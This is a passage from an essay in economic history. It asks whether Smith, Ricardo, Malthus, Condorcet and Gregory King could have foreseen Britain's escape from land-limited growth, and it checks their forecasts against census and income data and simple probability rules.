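Coal avoided this limit because it holds energy from plants that died hundreds of millions of years ago. People first used coal where a wall or a pan kept the fumes away from the product, as in boiling salt. By 1700 it was the usual fuel for brewers, brickmakers, glassmakers and many others. Iron smelters took longer to adopt it because its impurities spoiled the metal. Engines then turned coal into motion, so it could replace fodder as well as firewood. Coal's share of the energy used in England and Wales, including food and fodder, rose from 11 percent in the 1560s to 50 percent in the 1700s, 61 percent in the 1750s and 79 percent in the 1800s.

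To convert this into land, Wrigley calculates how much woodland would have given the same heat. He estimates two or three million acres for the coal England mined in 1700 and 11 million for 1800, more than a third of the country. Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* gives his figure as 15 million acres. That seems to be the same calculation for all of Britain, because he allows roughly an acre per ton, and British mines raised about 15 million tons, of which about 11 million came from England.

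That allowance is cautious because it assumes the higher of his two woodland yields. At one ton of wood per acre, the English figure doubles to 22 million acres. Warde (2025) gives a still higher estimate in *The rise of coal*. By his estimate, people were burning about ten times as much coal as wood at the start of the nineteenth century, when trees covered about a tenth of the country, so replacing the coal with wood would have required woodland the size of England.

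Without coal, Britain would not have planted 11 million acres of trees. People would have been colder, built in timber and bought more iron from Sweden, and the country would have had fewer people or poorer ones. The acreage measures how much heat the country was getting without using land for it, not how much of its growth depended on coal. Coal was cheaper for anyone who lived near a mine or a port, and the woods survived, so Warde also rejects the old explanation that the English turned to coal because they had run out of trees.

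### The premise that failed

Wrigley argues that the first premise failed. Once coal supplied heat and then power, production needed far less land per unit of output.

This is right for iron, bricks and steam power, but it doesn't fully answer Ricardo, whose argument depended on food, which a steam engine cannot produce. He had already conceded part of the point. In *On Profits* he wrote that everything workers need apart from food "may be increased almost without limit". He also thought that iron and copper goods would not become more expensive along with wheat, because they aren't made from anything that grows on the land.

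The premise about improvement failed for bread. Wrigley illustrates the change with 100 acres of wheat land. Around 1600, farmers left 30 acres fallow and got 8 bushels from each of the other 70 after setting aside seed, or 560 bushels. Around 1800, they left 16 fallow and got 18 bushels from each of the other 84, or 1,512 bushels. Between those dates, England's population roughly doubled, from 4.2 to 8.7 million, but the number of people working on the land hardly changed, and the country still grew most of its own food. In Harris's equation, better farming had more than offset the pressure on m for two hundred years.

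Coal contributed to this too. Lime-burners used coal to make the lime that farmers spread on acid soils. Burning coal instead of wood also freed land to grow food. Later, Britain paid for imported grain with manufactured goods. But English farming began improving long before steam mattered, so coal cannot be the whole explanation. Harris argues more generally that the economists underestimated how far technical change would keep transforming both farms and factories.

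Ricardo's rule was failing in his own country, but he lacked the figures to see it. Although the first census, in 1801, had already shown that the population was growing fast, nobody could have told him how many people had farmed in 1600. The improvement in Wrigley's 100 acres works out at half a percent a year, too slow for any one farmer to notice. Wrigley thinks the full figures might have tempted Ricardo to modify his theory.

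### What an observer in 1776 could have worked out

When *The Wealth of Nations* appeared, England already got well over half its energy from coal. As Warde points out, Smith saw that cheap coal helped the textile trades, whose workers sat indoors all year and needed warm rooms. A landowner who sold both fuels could have gone further and worked out how many acres of coppice each ton of coal replaced, using only the yield of a wood and the price of heat.

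It was harder to see that coal could also replace muscle. Wrigley quotes Mokyr's view that people in the eighteenth century did not suspect that a horse on a treadmill and a fire under a lime kiln were doing the same kind of thing. This is fair as a claim about physics, since James Joule did not measure how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat until the 1840s, but it understates what people could see in practice. Papin had compared firewood with rowers' rations in 1690, and any mine owner who replaced a team of horses with a Newcomen engine could compare the feed bill with the coal bill.

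The mine owner could not tell whether engines would ever pay anywhere else. Early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, some twenty times what a good engine needed a century later, so they made sense only where coal was almost free. Watt's first two engines for customers started work in 1776, the year Smith's book came out. One pumped water out of a colliery and the other blew air into a blast furnace, but neither could turn a wheel. Anyone predicting steam-driven mills that year would have had to assume an engine that nobody had yet built.

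Diminishing returns were also a good reason not to rely on coal. Miners take the shallow seams first, just as farmers take the best fields. Below about 90 to 150 feet, water came in faster than horses or waterwheels could usually remove it. Wrigley cites the historian Michael Flinn's judgement that without better pumps, British mining would probably have run into diminishing returns early in the eighteenth century. A consistent follower of Smith would have treated coal like a large area of new land, which could delay the stationary state but not prevent it.

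An observer in 1776 could have seen that the limit to growth was higher than England's acreage suggested, but had little reason to think there was no limit. Ricardo had less excuse for concluding in 1817 that growth must end, because by then steam engines were driving cotton mills and nearly all British iron was made with coke.

### How much did they miss?

Wrigley writes in a VoxEU article that the best-informed people of the time "firmly dismissed" the possibility of such a transformation. In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of a later book, he writes that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were "explicit in rejecting" lasting exponential growth. Richard Koebner in 1959 and Charles Kindleberger in 1976 made a stronger claim about Smith, arguing that he had hardly noticed the industrial changes around him.

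In Smith's defence, he began *The Wealth of Nations* with the division of labour, which he considered the greatest source of improvement in what workers could produce. In his example, ten men who split pin-making into separate tasks made 48,000 pins a day, when each alone might not have made twenty. He also thought that workers who repeat one task invent machines for it, and he gave the example of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on a steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, so that the valve worked itself and he could play.

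In this theory, growth feeds on itself because a bigger market allows more specialisation, which makes people richer and so enlarges the market again. The pin factory example suggests no natural end to this process. But Smith also held that farming could not be divided into separate tasks nearly as finely as manufacturing, so progress would be slowest where land mattered most. And although his story of the boy involves a coal-burning engine, it is about saving a worker trouble, and the lesson Smith drew from it was about specialisation.

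Ricardo's defenders can point to the chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In it he withdrew his earlier opinion that machines benefit every class, and accepted that they could throw people out of work and leave them worse off. He also described how wages rise as food becomes harder to grow, which gives employers a reason to install machines. On that view, the pressure on land itself speeds up mechanisation. This reasoning might have led Ricardo to question the stationary state, but he didn't take it that far, and he left the chapter on profits unchanged.

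A different defence is that Ricardo never meant the stationary state as a forecast. Harris reports that some of the economists and their contemporaries certainly read it as one for a time, but that scholars dispute how much weight Ricardo himself put on it. He was campaigning against the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. He argued that a small country that bought its food abroad could go on accumulating capital without much loss of profit. On this reading, he was warning what would happen if Parliament kept foreign wheat out. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, Britain came to import much of its grain, and profits did not collapse. This partly bears out Ricardo's argument, though even with trade, the world's supply of farmland would still limit growth.

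The defence answers the charge that these men ignored machines. It works less well on growth, because neither Smith nor Ricardo considered that improvement might keep outrunning the pressure on land for generation after generation. Macfarlane, in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, is more generous. He concludes that such able observers understood the agrarian world so well that their surprise shows how strange the escape from it was. This is persuasive about fuel, but the economists were wrong about farming, which was central to the world he says they understood.

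The belief that growth must end persisted after the conditions that had made it reasonable had changed. John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of the next generation, devoted a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) to the stationary state. By then coal supplied about nine-tenths of the country's energy. Mill still held, in a passage that Wrigley quotes, that all the materials of manufacture come from the land, so diminishing returns must ultimately apply to factories as well as farms. He thought that profits in rich countries were never far above the level at which investment would stop, and that only new inventions and the export of capital kept them above it.

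Mill differed from Smith and Ricardo mainly in that he did not mind growth ending. He thought that a society with enough wealth, a steady population and a fairer distribution could pursue better things than getting richer, and that people might do well to end growth before they had to. He kept the chapter making this argument in the 1871 edition, the last of his lifetime.

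## How did Condorcet and Malthus argue over the evidence of the past?

Unlike contemporaries who thought that growth had to end, the French mathematician Condorcet wrote in 1793 and 1794 that human life would go on improving, with no limit in sight. Malthus answered in 1798 that history did not support this. Both men claimed that past experience supported their view and explained how a forecaster should use it, so they were arguing about method as well as about the future.

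Condorcet never read Malthus's reply. He wrote while hiding from the revolutionary government. According to the introduction to the online extract *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*, the authorities arrested him soon after he finished, and he killed himself rather than wait for execution.

### Why Condorcet expected improvement to continue

Condorcet's forecast fills the last chapter of his outline of human history, titled *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* in the English translation of 1796. He begins the chapter by defending the idea of forecasting history. He argued that people who know the laws behind an event can predict it almost with certainty, and that those who don't can still predict it with fair probability from experience. He saw no reason why human affairs should be an exception, provided that forecasters claimed no more certainty than the number, consistency and accuracy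 of their observations allowed.

Condorcet relied on the trend of growing knowledge. One objection was that this growth must slow down, because there would eventually be too much for anyone to learn. He replied that people keep finding general laws that tie many facts together, so the same mind can take in more. A young man leaving school in Condorcet's day might know more mathematics than Newton had acquired through deep study. Condorcet also thought that even in the most advanced countries, barely one in fifty talented people got the education they needed, so schooling for everyone could greatly increase the number of scientists. Their discoveries would improve teaching, which would in turn speed up science.

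Condorcet expected living standards to rise. Machines and looms would make better goods with less labour and raw material, and a smaller piece of land would grow more useful food. The same land would support more people, each working less and living more comfortably. This combination of more people and higher living standards is close to what Kuznets later treated as the mark of modern growth.

Condorcet himself raised the objection that if each generation is richer and therefore larger, people might one day outgrow their food supply and sink back into misery. He thought that day was very far off and might never come, since nobody could say how good people would become at making food. If it did come, he argued, people would already have given up the superstitions that distorted their morals. They would choose to have fewer children, because they would care about the happiness of future people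 and see no point in merely adding to their number.

Benjamin Franklin had expressed a similar hope in a letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, reprinted as *To Joseph Priestly (8 February 1780)* (2012). He wrote that science was moving so fast that he sometimes regretted having been born so soon. In a thousand years, people might have unimaginable power over matter. They might make heavy loads weightless so they were easy to transport, cure every disease including old age, and double the produce of farms with less labour. Franklin's only argument was the speed of recent progress, and he wrote "may" and "perhaps" where Condorcet wrote of strong reasons to believe.

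### Ostriches, sheep and carnations

Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously in 1798, as a reply to Condorcet and to the English philosopher William Godwin, who had similar hopes. In the first chapter he imagines a writer who thinks that man will eventually turn into an ostrich. Malthus admits that he can't prove this writer wrong. But he says the writer should show that people's necks have been getting longer, their lips harder, and their hair slightly more like feathers before expecting any reasonable person to listen. Until then, Malthus thinks it is a waste of time to describe how happy people will be when they can run like ostriches.

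Malthus held that anyone who predicts a great change must point to signs of it in past experience, because without such signs one guess is as good as another. He applied this rule to Godwin's suggestion that sexual desire might fade, and found that desire seemed as strong as it had been two or four thousand years earlier. He also applied it to Condorcet's prediction that people would live longer and longer. Diet, climate and habits affected how long individuals lived, but he saw no lasting increase in lifespan since the earliest records.

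The rule does not settle cases where there has been real progress, as with farm animals. Malthus argued that such progress can have a limit even if nobody can say where it is. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs, and they were getting them. If each generation could always improve on the last, the heads and legs would eventually shrink to nothing, which is absurd, so there must be a limit. Malthus was sure that the head of a Leicestershire sheep would never be as small as a rat's. Similarly, nobody could claim to have seen the finest carnation that would ever grow, but anyone could safely say that no carnation would ever reach the size of a large cabbage.

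Condorcet had already drawn much the same distinction. Suppose that people live 30 years on average, and that each century closes half of the remaining gap to 60. The average rises to 45, then 52.5, then 56.25, and keeps rising without ever reaching 60. If each century adds five years instead, the average eventually passes any given number. Condorcet called both kinds of progress "indefinite" and admitted that he didn't know which kind human improvement was. Keith Baker's new translation of the chapter, Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), often uses "betterment" where older versions have "perfectibility", because "perfectibility" suggests a final state of perfection more strongly than the French word did.

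So the sheep example refutes less of Condorcet's argument than Malthus supposed. It shows that a limit can exist without being visible, but not how far away the limit is. Average incomes in the rich countries have risen about tenfold since Malthus wrote, which was possible whether or not they will one day stop rising. Malthus needed a different argument to show that improvement would stop soon.

### Seven million people and their food

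Malthus built his argument on two assumptions, which he called postulates: people need food, and "the passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is. He concluded that a population with enough to eat will keep multiplying. He took his estimate of how fast from the United States, where land was plentiful, people married young, and the population had doubled in 25 years.

Food, he thought, could not keep up. The most he would allow was that Britain might double its harvest in the first 25 years, by ploughing more land and farming it better. In each later period of 25 years it might add the same amount again, though he thought even this was far beyond the truth. He took the population of the island to be 7 million. After n periods, the population P and the number F that the food could support, both in millions, would be

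$$P = 7\times 2^{n}, \qquad F = 7\,(1+n)$$

After a century (n = 4), there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million, leaving 77 million with nothing to eat.

A larger food supply would only delay the outcome. If Britain had started with ten times as much food, and added ten times as much in each period, the population would still have caught up in about 150 years, because doubling eventually overtakes any growth by equal steps. The argument therefore depends on whether food grows by equal steps and whether people go on having as many children as they can feed.

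Malthus used the figure of 112 million people, which he did not expect the population to reach, to show that something must hold numbers down, mostly hunger, disease and vice. Condorcet had put the clash between population and food in the distant future, but Malthus thought it had gone on throughout history and would keep preventing any great and lasting improvement in the lives of the poor. He also offered some evidence from his own country, writing that Britain had grown much richer since 1688 but that the labouring poor had gained little or nothing from it.

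### What had happened by 1901

The first census, three years after the *Essay*, found about 10.5 million people in Great Britain, 50% more than Malthus had assumed. The table compares his figures with the totals in A Vision of Britain through Time's *Total Population*. It also shows what his food allowance would have been if he had started from the right number. The populations for 1826 and 1876 are estimates based on the censuses before and after each year.

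| Year | Doubling every 25 years, millions | His food allowance, millions fed | The same allowance from 10.5 million | Actual population, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1826 | 14 | 14 | 21 | 15.1 |
| 1851 | 28 | 21 | 31.5 | 20.7 |
| 1876 | 56 | 28 | 42 | 27.8 |
| 1901 | 112 | 35 | 52.5 | 37.0 |

The population grew three and a half times, so it doubled about every 55 years. Even in the fastest decade, 1811 to 1821, the numbers for England and Wales in A Vision of Britain through Time's *Population and Rates of Increase* imply a doubling time of 42 years. This alone does not refute Malthus, who had said that a population doubles in 25 years only when nothing holds it back.

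Malthus's forecast failed on living standards. At the growth rates that Crafts and Mills estimate, income per head more than doubled between 1801 and 1901. Working people got much of their share late. Marginal Revolution's *The arrival of cheap food in England* (2020) quotes an account that dates a steep rise in their living standards to the years after 1870. People also ate more. *How Many Calories?* (Harris, Floud and Hong, 2015) discusses estimates of about 2,450 calories a day per person in England and Wales in 1800 and nearly 3,000 just before the First World War. Combined with population growth, these estimates imply that the total food supply more than quadrupled in about a century, which is still less than the fivefold increase that Malthus had allowed for and thought absurdly generous.

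Much of that food came from abroad, however, and his calculation was about what the island could grow. By one estimate that Harris and colleagues report, home-grown grain and potatoes gave each person 1,060 calories a day in 1871, and imports raised this to 1,796. The imported share of meat rose from 14 percent in 1872 to 42 percent in 1912, as refrigerated ships brought it from as far away as New Zealand. A local history site, Hoby and District History's *Food Production in the First World War*, puts imports at 60 percent of all food in 1914. If that is right, British farms were feeding the equivalent of only about 16 million people. They could have fed more, but cheap American grain had made much of their wheat unprofitable, so the figure is weak evidence of what the soil could have produced.

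Britain paid for these imports largely with manufactured goods and coal. Farming's share of national income fell from about a third in 1801 to 6 or 7 percent in 1901, according to Mathias, in *Agriculture 1815–1914*. Malthus had judged manufactures by whether they added to the country's food, and concluded that they did little for the poor. Once Britain could exchange cotton cloth for wheat on a large scale, cotton mills fed people almost as directly as farms did. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, cheaper food was the chief reason British real incomes rose after the 1850s.

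Family size also changed in a way that Malthus's theory did not allow for. In England and Wales there were 38 births for every 100 people in the decade from 1871, and 32 in the decade from 1891, although families were better off than ever. Incomes had already been rising for half a century before this drop, because production grew faster than population, so the drop can't explain that earlier rise. But it does show that people with more money don't always use it to raise more children, which Condorcet had thought possible.

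### How the two forecasts score

Condorcet is the first writer discussed here who meets the third grade, lasting growth of income per head. He expected ordinary people to become better off over many generations while their numbers grew. But he gave no rate, so a rise of a tenth of a percent a year would have fitted his words just as well as the growth that actually happened. He doesn't meet the first two grades, because he mentioned looms and machines only in general terms and named no source of power. He also misses the fourth, because he thought the French and the Americans were the most advanced peoples and had little good to say of the British government.

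Some of Condorcet's other predictions held up well. He expected all of the Americas to become independent soon, and most of the region was by 1825. He proposed that people pool their savings to support the old, widows and orphans, using the mathematics of life expectancy. He also expected women to gain equal rights. But he wrote, too, that the religions of the East would soon collapse, that sugar growing in Africa would end the slave trade, and that a universal language would make error almost impossible. A reader in 1796 who accepted his reasoning about incomes would have had much the same grounds for accepting these last three predictions.

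Franklin's remark about farms, which implied more food from fewer hours of work, comes near the third grade, but he greatly underestimated the increase. If his thousand years apply to the harvest too, doubling it would take growth of only 0.07 percent a year, hardly faster than English incomes grew in the Middle Ages. An acre of British wheat now yields about six times what it did in 1800. Franklin was also wrong in suggesting that cargo could be made weightless.

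Malthus reaches none of the grades, because he argued that the third could not happen. His description of the past was much better than his forecast. Incomes had grown only slowly over the previous century, and most economic historians accept some version of his account of why earlier gains had disappeared.

### Was Malthus's rule a good one?

Condorcet and Malthus both reasoned from causes as well as from precedent. Condorcet extended a past trend, the growth of knowledge, and then gave causes for it, such as better teaching. Malthus demanded precedents from others, but he deduced his own conclusion from two postulates. He took the doubling time of population from American experience. He based his claim that food grows by equal steps on a judgement about the quality of land, without a series of harvests to support it.

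Condorcet and Malthus started from the same principle, that the laws of nature are constant. Condorcet inferred that the causes of past progress would keep working, and Malthus that people would keep needing food and wanting sex. Both were right, but a forecaster cannot work out from the principle which of these constant causes will matter more.

The rule is a sound way to judge claims about marvels. It would have kept a reader from believing in weightless cargo or endless life, and it is easy to apply. It is also fair, because the other side remains free to produce evidence. But a lack of signs only makes a change less likely, not impossible. Malthus admitted this when he wrote about the ostrich but overlooked it when he wrote about the poor, where he called his own argument "conclusive" if its premises were true.

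The rule works less well for changes that have few precedents. *The growing dependence of Britain on trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) uses a model of world trade to estimate that trade had only a small effect on British welfare in the 1760s and a very large one in the 1850s. A careful reader of the record in 1798 would have found little to suggest that foreign farms would one day supply most of Britain's bread. Similarly, Malthus was right that the records showed no lasting increase in how long people lived, but average life expectancy in England has roughly doubled since he wrote, mainly because far fewer children die.

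Elsewhere there were signs, which Malthus either missed or explained away. English farms had been raising their output for two centuries with hardly any more workers, as Wrigley's wheat figures show. The *Essay* itself describes English people of every class who put off marriage because they feared they could not support a family. This was evidence that desire need not lead to births. But when Condorcet suggested that people might limit births on purpose, Malthus assumed he meant either promiscuity or something "unnatural", and rejected the idea on moral grounds. In the much longer edition of 1803, he gave more weight to late marriage, which he called moral restraint, and was more hopeful about the future as a result.

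The ostrich example also makes it easy to overlook that a forecaster has to choose which signs to check, because everyone knows what a person turning into a bird would look like. It was less clear in 1798 what a country on its way to lasting growth would look like. Malthus looked mainly at what labourers could afford to eat, and found little change. He would have found much more change if he had looked at how much coal the country burned, or how much yarn a spinner could make in a day.

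## What would the records of 1700 or 1750 have led a forecaster to expect?

Malthus demanded signs from the past before he would believe in a great change. The simplest way to forecast from the past is to assume that growth will continue at the same rate. In 1700, that method would have predicted that English people would be about 10 percent richer by 1850. By Crafts and Mills's growth rates, they were about 90 percent richer. A forecaster could also have counted the centuries without lasting growth and put the chance of it starting in the next century at roughly 1 to 5 percent.

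### Gregory King's 11 million

In the 1690s, Gregory King used past trends to forecast England's population. He was a herald who recorded coats of arms and family trees, and he also estimated the number, ages and incomes of England's people. His best-known figure is that England would have about 11 million people by 2300. Charles Davenant published some of King's results in 1699, and they now appear in an edition of William Petty's *Essays on Mankind and Political Arithmetic*.

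He put the population of England and Wales at 5.5 million, which is close to modern estimates, and thought it had doubled since 1260, about 435 years earlier. He expected the next doubling to take about 600 years, an increase of roughly 900,000 people each century.

King's second method was to work from causes. He estimated 190,000 births and 170,000 burials a year, a gain of 20,000. From this he subtracted 4,000 for plagues, 3,500 for wars, 2,500 for sailors who died at sea and 1,000 for emigrants to the colonies. That left 9,000 a year, which agreed with his trend.

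| Year | King's projection, millions | Census of England and Wales, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 6.4 | 8.9 (1801) |
| 1900 | 7.4 | 32.5 (1901) |
| 2000 | 8.3 | 52.0 (2001) |
| 2300 | 11.0 | |

The censuses of 1811 and 1821 counted 10.2 million and 12.0 million people, so the population passed 11 million in about 1816, nearly five centuries before King's date.

The deductions caused much of King's error. If he had left them out and let the population grow each year by 20,000 for every 5.5 million people, he would have got about 8 million for 1801, only a tenth too low. Davenant called the deductions "very reasonable", and they were, because plague had recurred for three centuries and nobody in the 1690s could know that the epidemic of the 1660s had been England's last.

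More accurate history would have made King's forecast worse. He assumed that England had 2.8 million people in 1300 and had grown steadily since. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, recent estimates put the population before the Black Death at about 4.5 to 6 million. It had then halved, and by 1700 had roughly returned to its level of four hundred years earlier. A forecaster who knew this would have had little reason to expect any growth.

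Petty had noticed in 1682 that two trends could not both continue. He thought London's population doubled every 40 years and England's every 360. At those rates London would have had more people than the whole of England by about 1840, so he concluded that the city must stop growing before 1800. London kept growing for more than a century after 1800 because the rest of the country also began to grow much faster.

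### A tenth richer by 1850

Suppose that someone in 1700 had a series for income per head. At 0.07 percent a year, incomes would rise over the next 150 years by a factor of

$$1.0007^{150} \approx 1.11$$

or 11 percent. That rate is towards the low end of modern estimates for the centuries before 1700. Broadberry puts growth at 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700, and Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, put it at 0.20 percent from 1270.

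| Trend extended from 1700 | Growth, percent a year | Predicted gain by 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| 1270 to 1663, outside the Black Death (Crafts and Mills) | 0.03 | 5 percent |
| Illustrative rate | 0.07 | 11 percent |
| 1086 to 1700 (Broadberry) | 0.13 | 22 percent |
| 1270 to 1700 (Broadberry and colleagues) | 0.20 | 35 percent |
| 1650 to 1700 (Broadberry) | 0.82 | 240 percent |
| What happened | | about 90 percent |

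Extending any of the long trends forward gives too little growth, while extending the recent one gives far too much. A forecaster could have got nearly any answer by choosing where the trend began, and the figures don't show which starting date is right.

Extrapolation might also have looked successful for a hundred years. At 0.20 percent a year, incomes would have risen 22 percent between 1700 and 1800. The sociologist Jack Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, argues that this is almost exactly what happened. Broadberry's figures show faster growth after 1750, but Goldstone thinks they greatly overstate farm output. Those figures imply that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person a year in the first decade of the nineteenth century, slightly more than the beef and pork that people in China ate in 2018. With a lower figure for farming, income growth over the whole century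 comes to 0.19 percent a year. On this view, the old trend held until 1800 and failed soon afterward.

Other series pointed to faster change. King also estimated the country's "actual stock", or accumulated wealth, at £25 million in 1600 and £86 million in 1688. At that growth rate, 1.4 percent a year, the nation's wealth would have increased eightfold between 1700 and 1850. Part of the increase King recorded came from higher prices, and his figure for 1600 can't have been much more than a guess. He used the series to forecast only that England would make up its losses from the latest war with France by about 1705.

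### Counting the centuries

A forecaster cannot tell from a growth rate how likely the trend is to break. In the 1770s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula, now called the rule of succession, that can estimate this probability. It is meant for someone who knows only how often an event has happened.

Suppose that every century has the same chance p of starting lasting growth, and that p could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value likelier than another. The probability of n centuries in a row without lasting growth is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A long run of such centuries makes a large p hard to believe. Averaging over all values of p, and giving each a weight according to how well it fits the record, gives the chance for the next century:

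$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

With no record, the rule gives a one-half chance of lasting growth in the next century. The chance falls to a third after one century without lasting growth, and to a quarter after two. The rule works as if the forecaster had added two imaginary centuries to the record, one with lasting growth and one without.

| Where the count begins | Centuries by 1700 | Chance for the next century |
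|---|---|---|
| The birth of Christ | 17 | 5 percent |
| The first cities and writing | about 50 | 2 percent |
| The beginnings of farming | about 100 | 1 percent |

Counting in decades instead of centuries makes hardly any difference. After 170 decades without lasting growth, the rule gives a 5.5 percent chance that it will begin in one of the next ten.

Counting by region matters more, at least for predicting where growth would start. Suppose the world had 20 regions as advanced as Britain, each with 17 centuries of history without lasting growth. The chance that lasting growth would begin in at least one of them in the next century is still 5.5 percent, but the chance for Britain is 0.3 percent. So this method could never have met the fourth grade, which requires naming the place.

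The estimate depends most on which centuries the forecaster treats as comparable. A forecaster who thought that printing had changed everything might have counted only the two full centuries since Gutenberg, and would have got 25 percent. But leaving out the earlier centuries requires a judgement about causes, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Laplace accepted that such judgements should count. Using the example of the sunrise, he wrote that people who understand why the sun rises should be much more confident that it will rise tomorrow than his formula implies.

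### Was 2 percent wrong?

Events with a 2 percent chance happen one time in fifty, so the industrial revolution does not by itself show that the forecast was bad. Nobody can repeat the test, since there was only one industrial revolution, but a forecaster who gives many events a 2 percent chance can be scored on whether about one in fifty of them happen.

Imagine that one forecaster gives 2 percent at the start of every century, for 50 centuries without lasting growth and then for the century in which it begins. Another gives 20 percent every time. A common scoring method takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, squares it, and adds up the results. Lower totals are better:

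$$50\times0.02^2+0.98^2=0.98, \qquad 50\times0.20^2+0.80^2=2.64$$

A cautious forecaster who never expected a transformation would have been right far more often than one who always expected it, despite being wrong in the last century. The forecaster who always expected a transformation would have looked wise in 1800, but only after thousands of years of being wrong.

So 2 percent was a reasonable forecast for a century picked at random from history, even though the unlikely change happened. But it was too low if people in 1700 had evidence that their own century was unusual, and some existed. England already got about half its energy from coal, which no large country had done before. The rule can't use this evidence because it treats all centuries alike. Models fitted to ten thousand years of data drop that assumption and let the chance of change rise as the world economy grows.

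Two percent was still a better forecast than Ricardo's, which left permanent growth no chance at all.

### Booms that had faded

By 1750 a visitor to Britain could see prosperity in its busy ports, new workshops and well-stocked shops. Anyone familiar with history would also have known that other countries had prospered and then stalled. In *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History* (2002), Goldstone called such booms "efflorescences", or flowerings. Better farming, transport or manufacturing raises output for a few decades, trade expands, and population and incomes rise. Then the improvements have spread as far as they can, no comparable ones follow, and population growth uses up any further gains. Countries often keep most of the earlier gains but stop getting richer.

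Holland is the best-measured case. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, its income per head grew by 56 percent while its population grew by 37 percent. Someone applying Kuznets's test in 1595 would have concluded that modern growth had begun in Amsterdam. From 1800 to 1807, Dutch income per head was only 4.4 percent above its level in the 1590s.

Song China (960–1279) had printed books, paper money, large cities and ironworks that burned coke. Edwards (2013) argues in *Economic Revolution* that China went through an economic revolution then, nearly a thousand years before England's, though with slower growth and without modern science. Europeans in 1750 knew little about the Song economy, but they had Marco Polo's account of a rich and crowded China from just after the dynasty fell. Smith thought travellers of his own day described the country in almost the same terms, and took this as a sign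 that its economy had stopped growing long ago.

England had its own boom in the late seventeenth century, when weavers found a large export market for the "new draperies", cloths lighter than traditional English woollens. Goldstone calculates from Broadberry's data that industrial output per head rose 73 percent between 1650 and 1700, but only 8.6 percent in the next fifty years. Income per head grew by 0.18 percent a year from the 1700s to the 1750s, the same as its average rate since the thirteenth century. So in 1750 the English boom seemed to be fading, as the Dutch one had.

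Goldstone lists seven earlier booms that didn't last: classical Athens, Rome in the second century, Song China, Baghdad under the caliphs, medieval Europe, Renaissance Italy and Holland. If these are the reference class, the rule of succession gives the next boom one chance in nine of lasting. That is several times the chance we get by counting centuries, because a country that is already growing is more likely to achieve lasting growth than one that isn't. But a forecaster should still have expected Britain's prosperity to level off.

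The same history also supports a slightly more hopeful forecast. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, stresses that after the Black Death England and Holland mostly kept their income gains, while incomes in much of Europe and Asia fell back after each period of growth. A forecaster who noticed this could reasonably have expected Britain to stay rich and to start its next boom from a higher level, but predicting that the boom would never end would have gone well beyond this evidence.

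### What people could measure

All these calculations use figures that no one had at the time. Governments in western Europe and North America began publishing national accounts only around the Second World War. King came closest to producing such accounts in the seventeenth century. He divided the English into 26 ranks, from lords to vagrants. He estimated that in 1688 they earned £43.5 million, or nearly £8 a head, and saved about £2.4 million of it. He reckoned that more than half the people, including labourers, cottagers and common seamen, spent more than they earned and so reduced the nation's wealth.

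King's table covered a single year, so it could not show whether incomes were rising. Other people could not easily build on it either. According to the University of York's *Gregory King*, he seems to have used confidential government information, and his manuscripts were not published for about a century, apart from the extracts in Davenant's books.

People did not even agree on whether the population was growing. The House of Commons passed a bill for a census in 1753, but it failed in the Lords after opponents attacked it as a threat to English liberty. Around 1780 Richard Price, a minister and expert on life insurance, argued that the population had fallen by about a quarter since 1688. He compared about 1.3 million houses in old hearth-tax records with about 950,000 in the window-tax returns of 1777. Critics such as the clergyman John Howlett replied that window-tax officials had left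 out many cottages whose occupants were too poor to pay. Howlett used parish registers instead and concluded that the population had risen by about a third. The true increase was around 40 percent.

Price was a capable mathematician, but he believed that England's population was falling during one of the fastest increases in English history. If he had been right, England would have resembled Holland, whose population was shrinking. The first census, in 1801, made his view untenable.

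Wages were easier to observe but misleading. Unskilled building workers in England could buy slightly less with a day's pay in 1800 than in 1730, according to the series that Bouscasse and colleagues use. Someone who judged progress by wages would have seen none in the decades when inventors produced the spinning jenny and Watt's engine.

Historians who have since reconstructed the national figures still disagree about how incomes changed in these decades. Broadberry finds that British income per head rose by about a fifth between 1750 and 1800. According to Goldstone, Alessandro Nuvolari and Mattia Ricci estimate that English income per head fell by almost a fifth over the same years.

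### A forecaster with the data of 2025

Suppose, then, that someone in 1750 had the best modern estimates of everything up to that date. Bouscasse and colleagues offer a good test, because they measured productivity, which can rise for a long time before wages do. Taking logarithms of their wage equation gives

$$\ln A = \ln W + \alpha \ln L + \text{constant}$$

where A is productivity, W the real wage, L the number of workers and α the weight of land in production. They took wages and population from historical records, and estimated how strongly the two were linked from the Black Death, which suddenly killed a large part of the workforce. In their simplest version, α is 0.7. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by a factor of 2 to the power 0.7, or 62 percent, since otherwise the crowding would have pushed wages down. Growth that is invisible in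 wages therefore shows up in this measure.

They find no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The date of 1600 is only their best guess. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 60 percent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it came before 1680.

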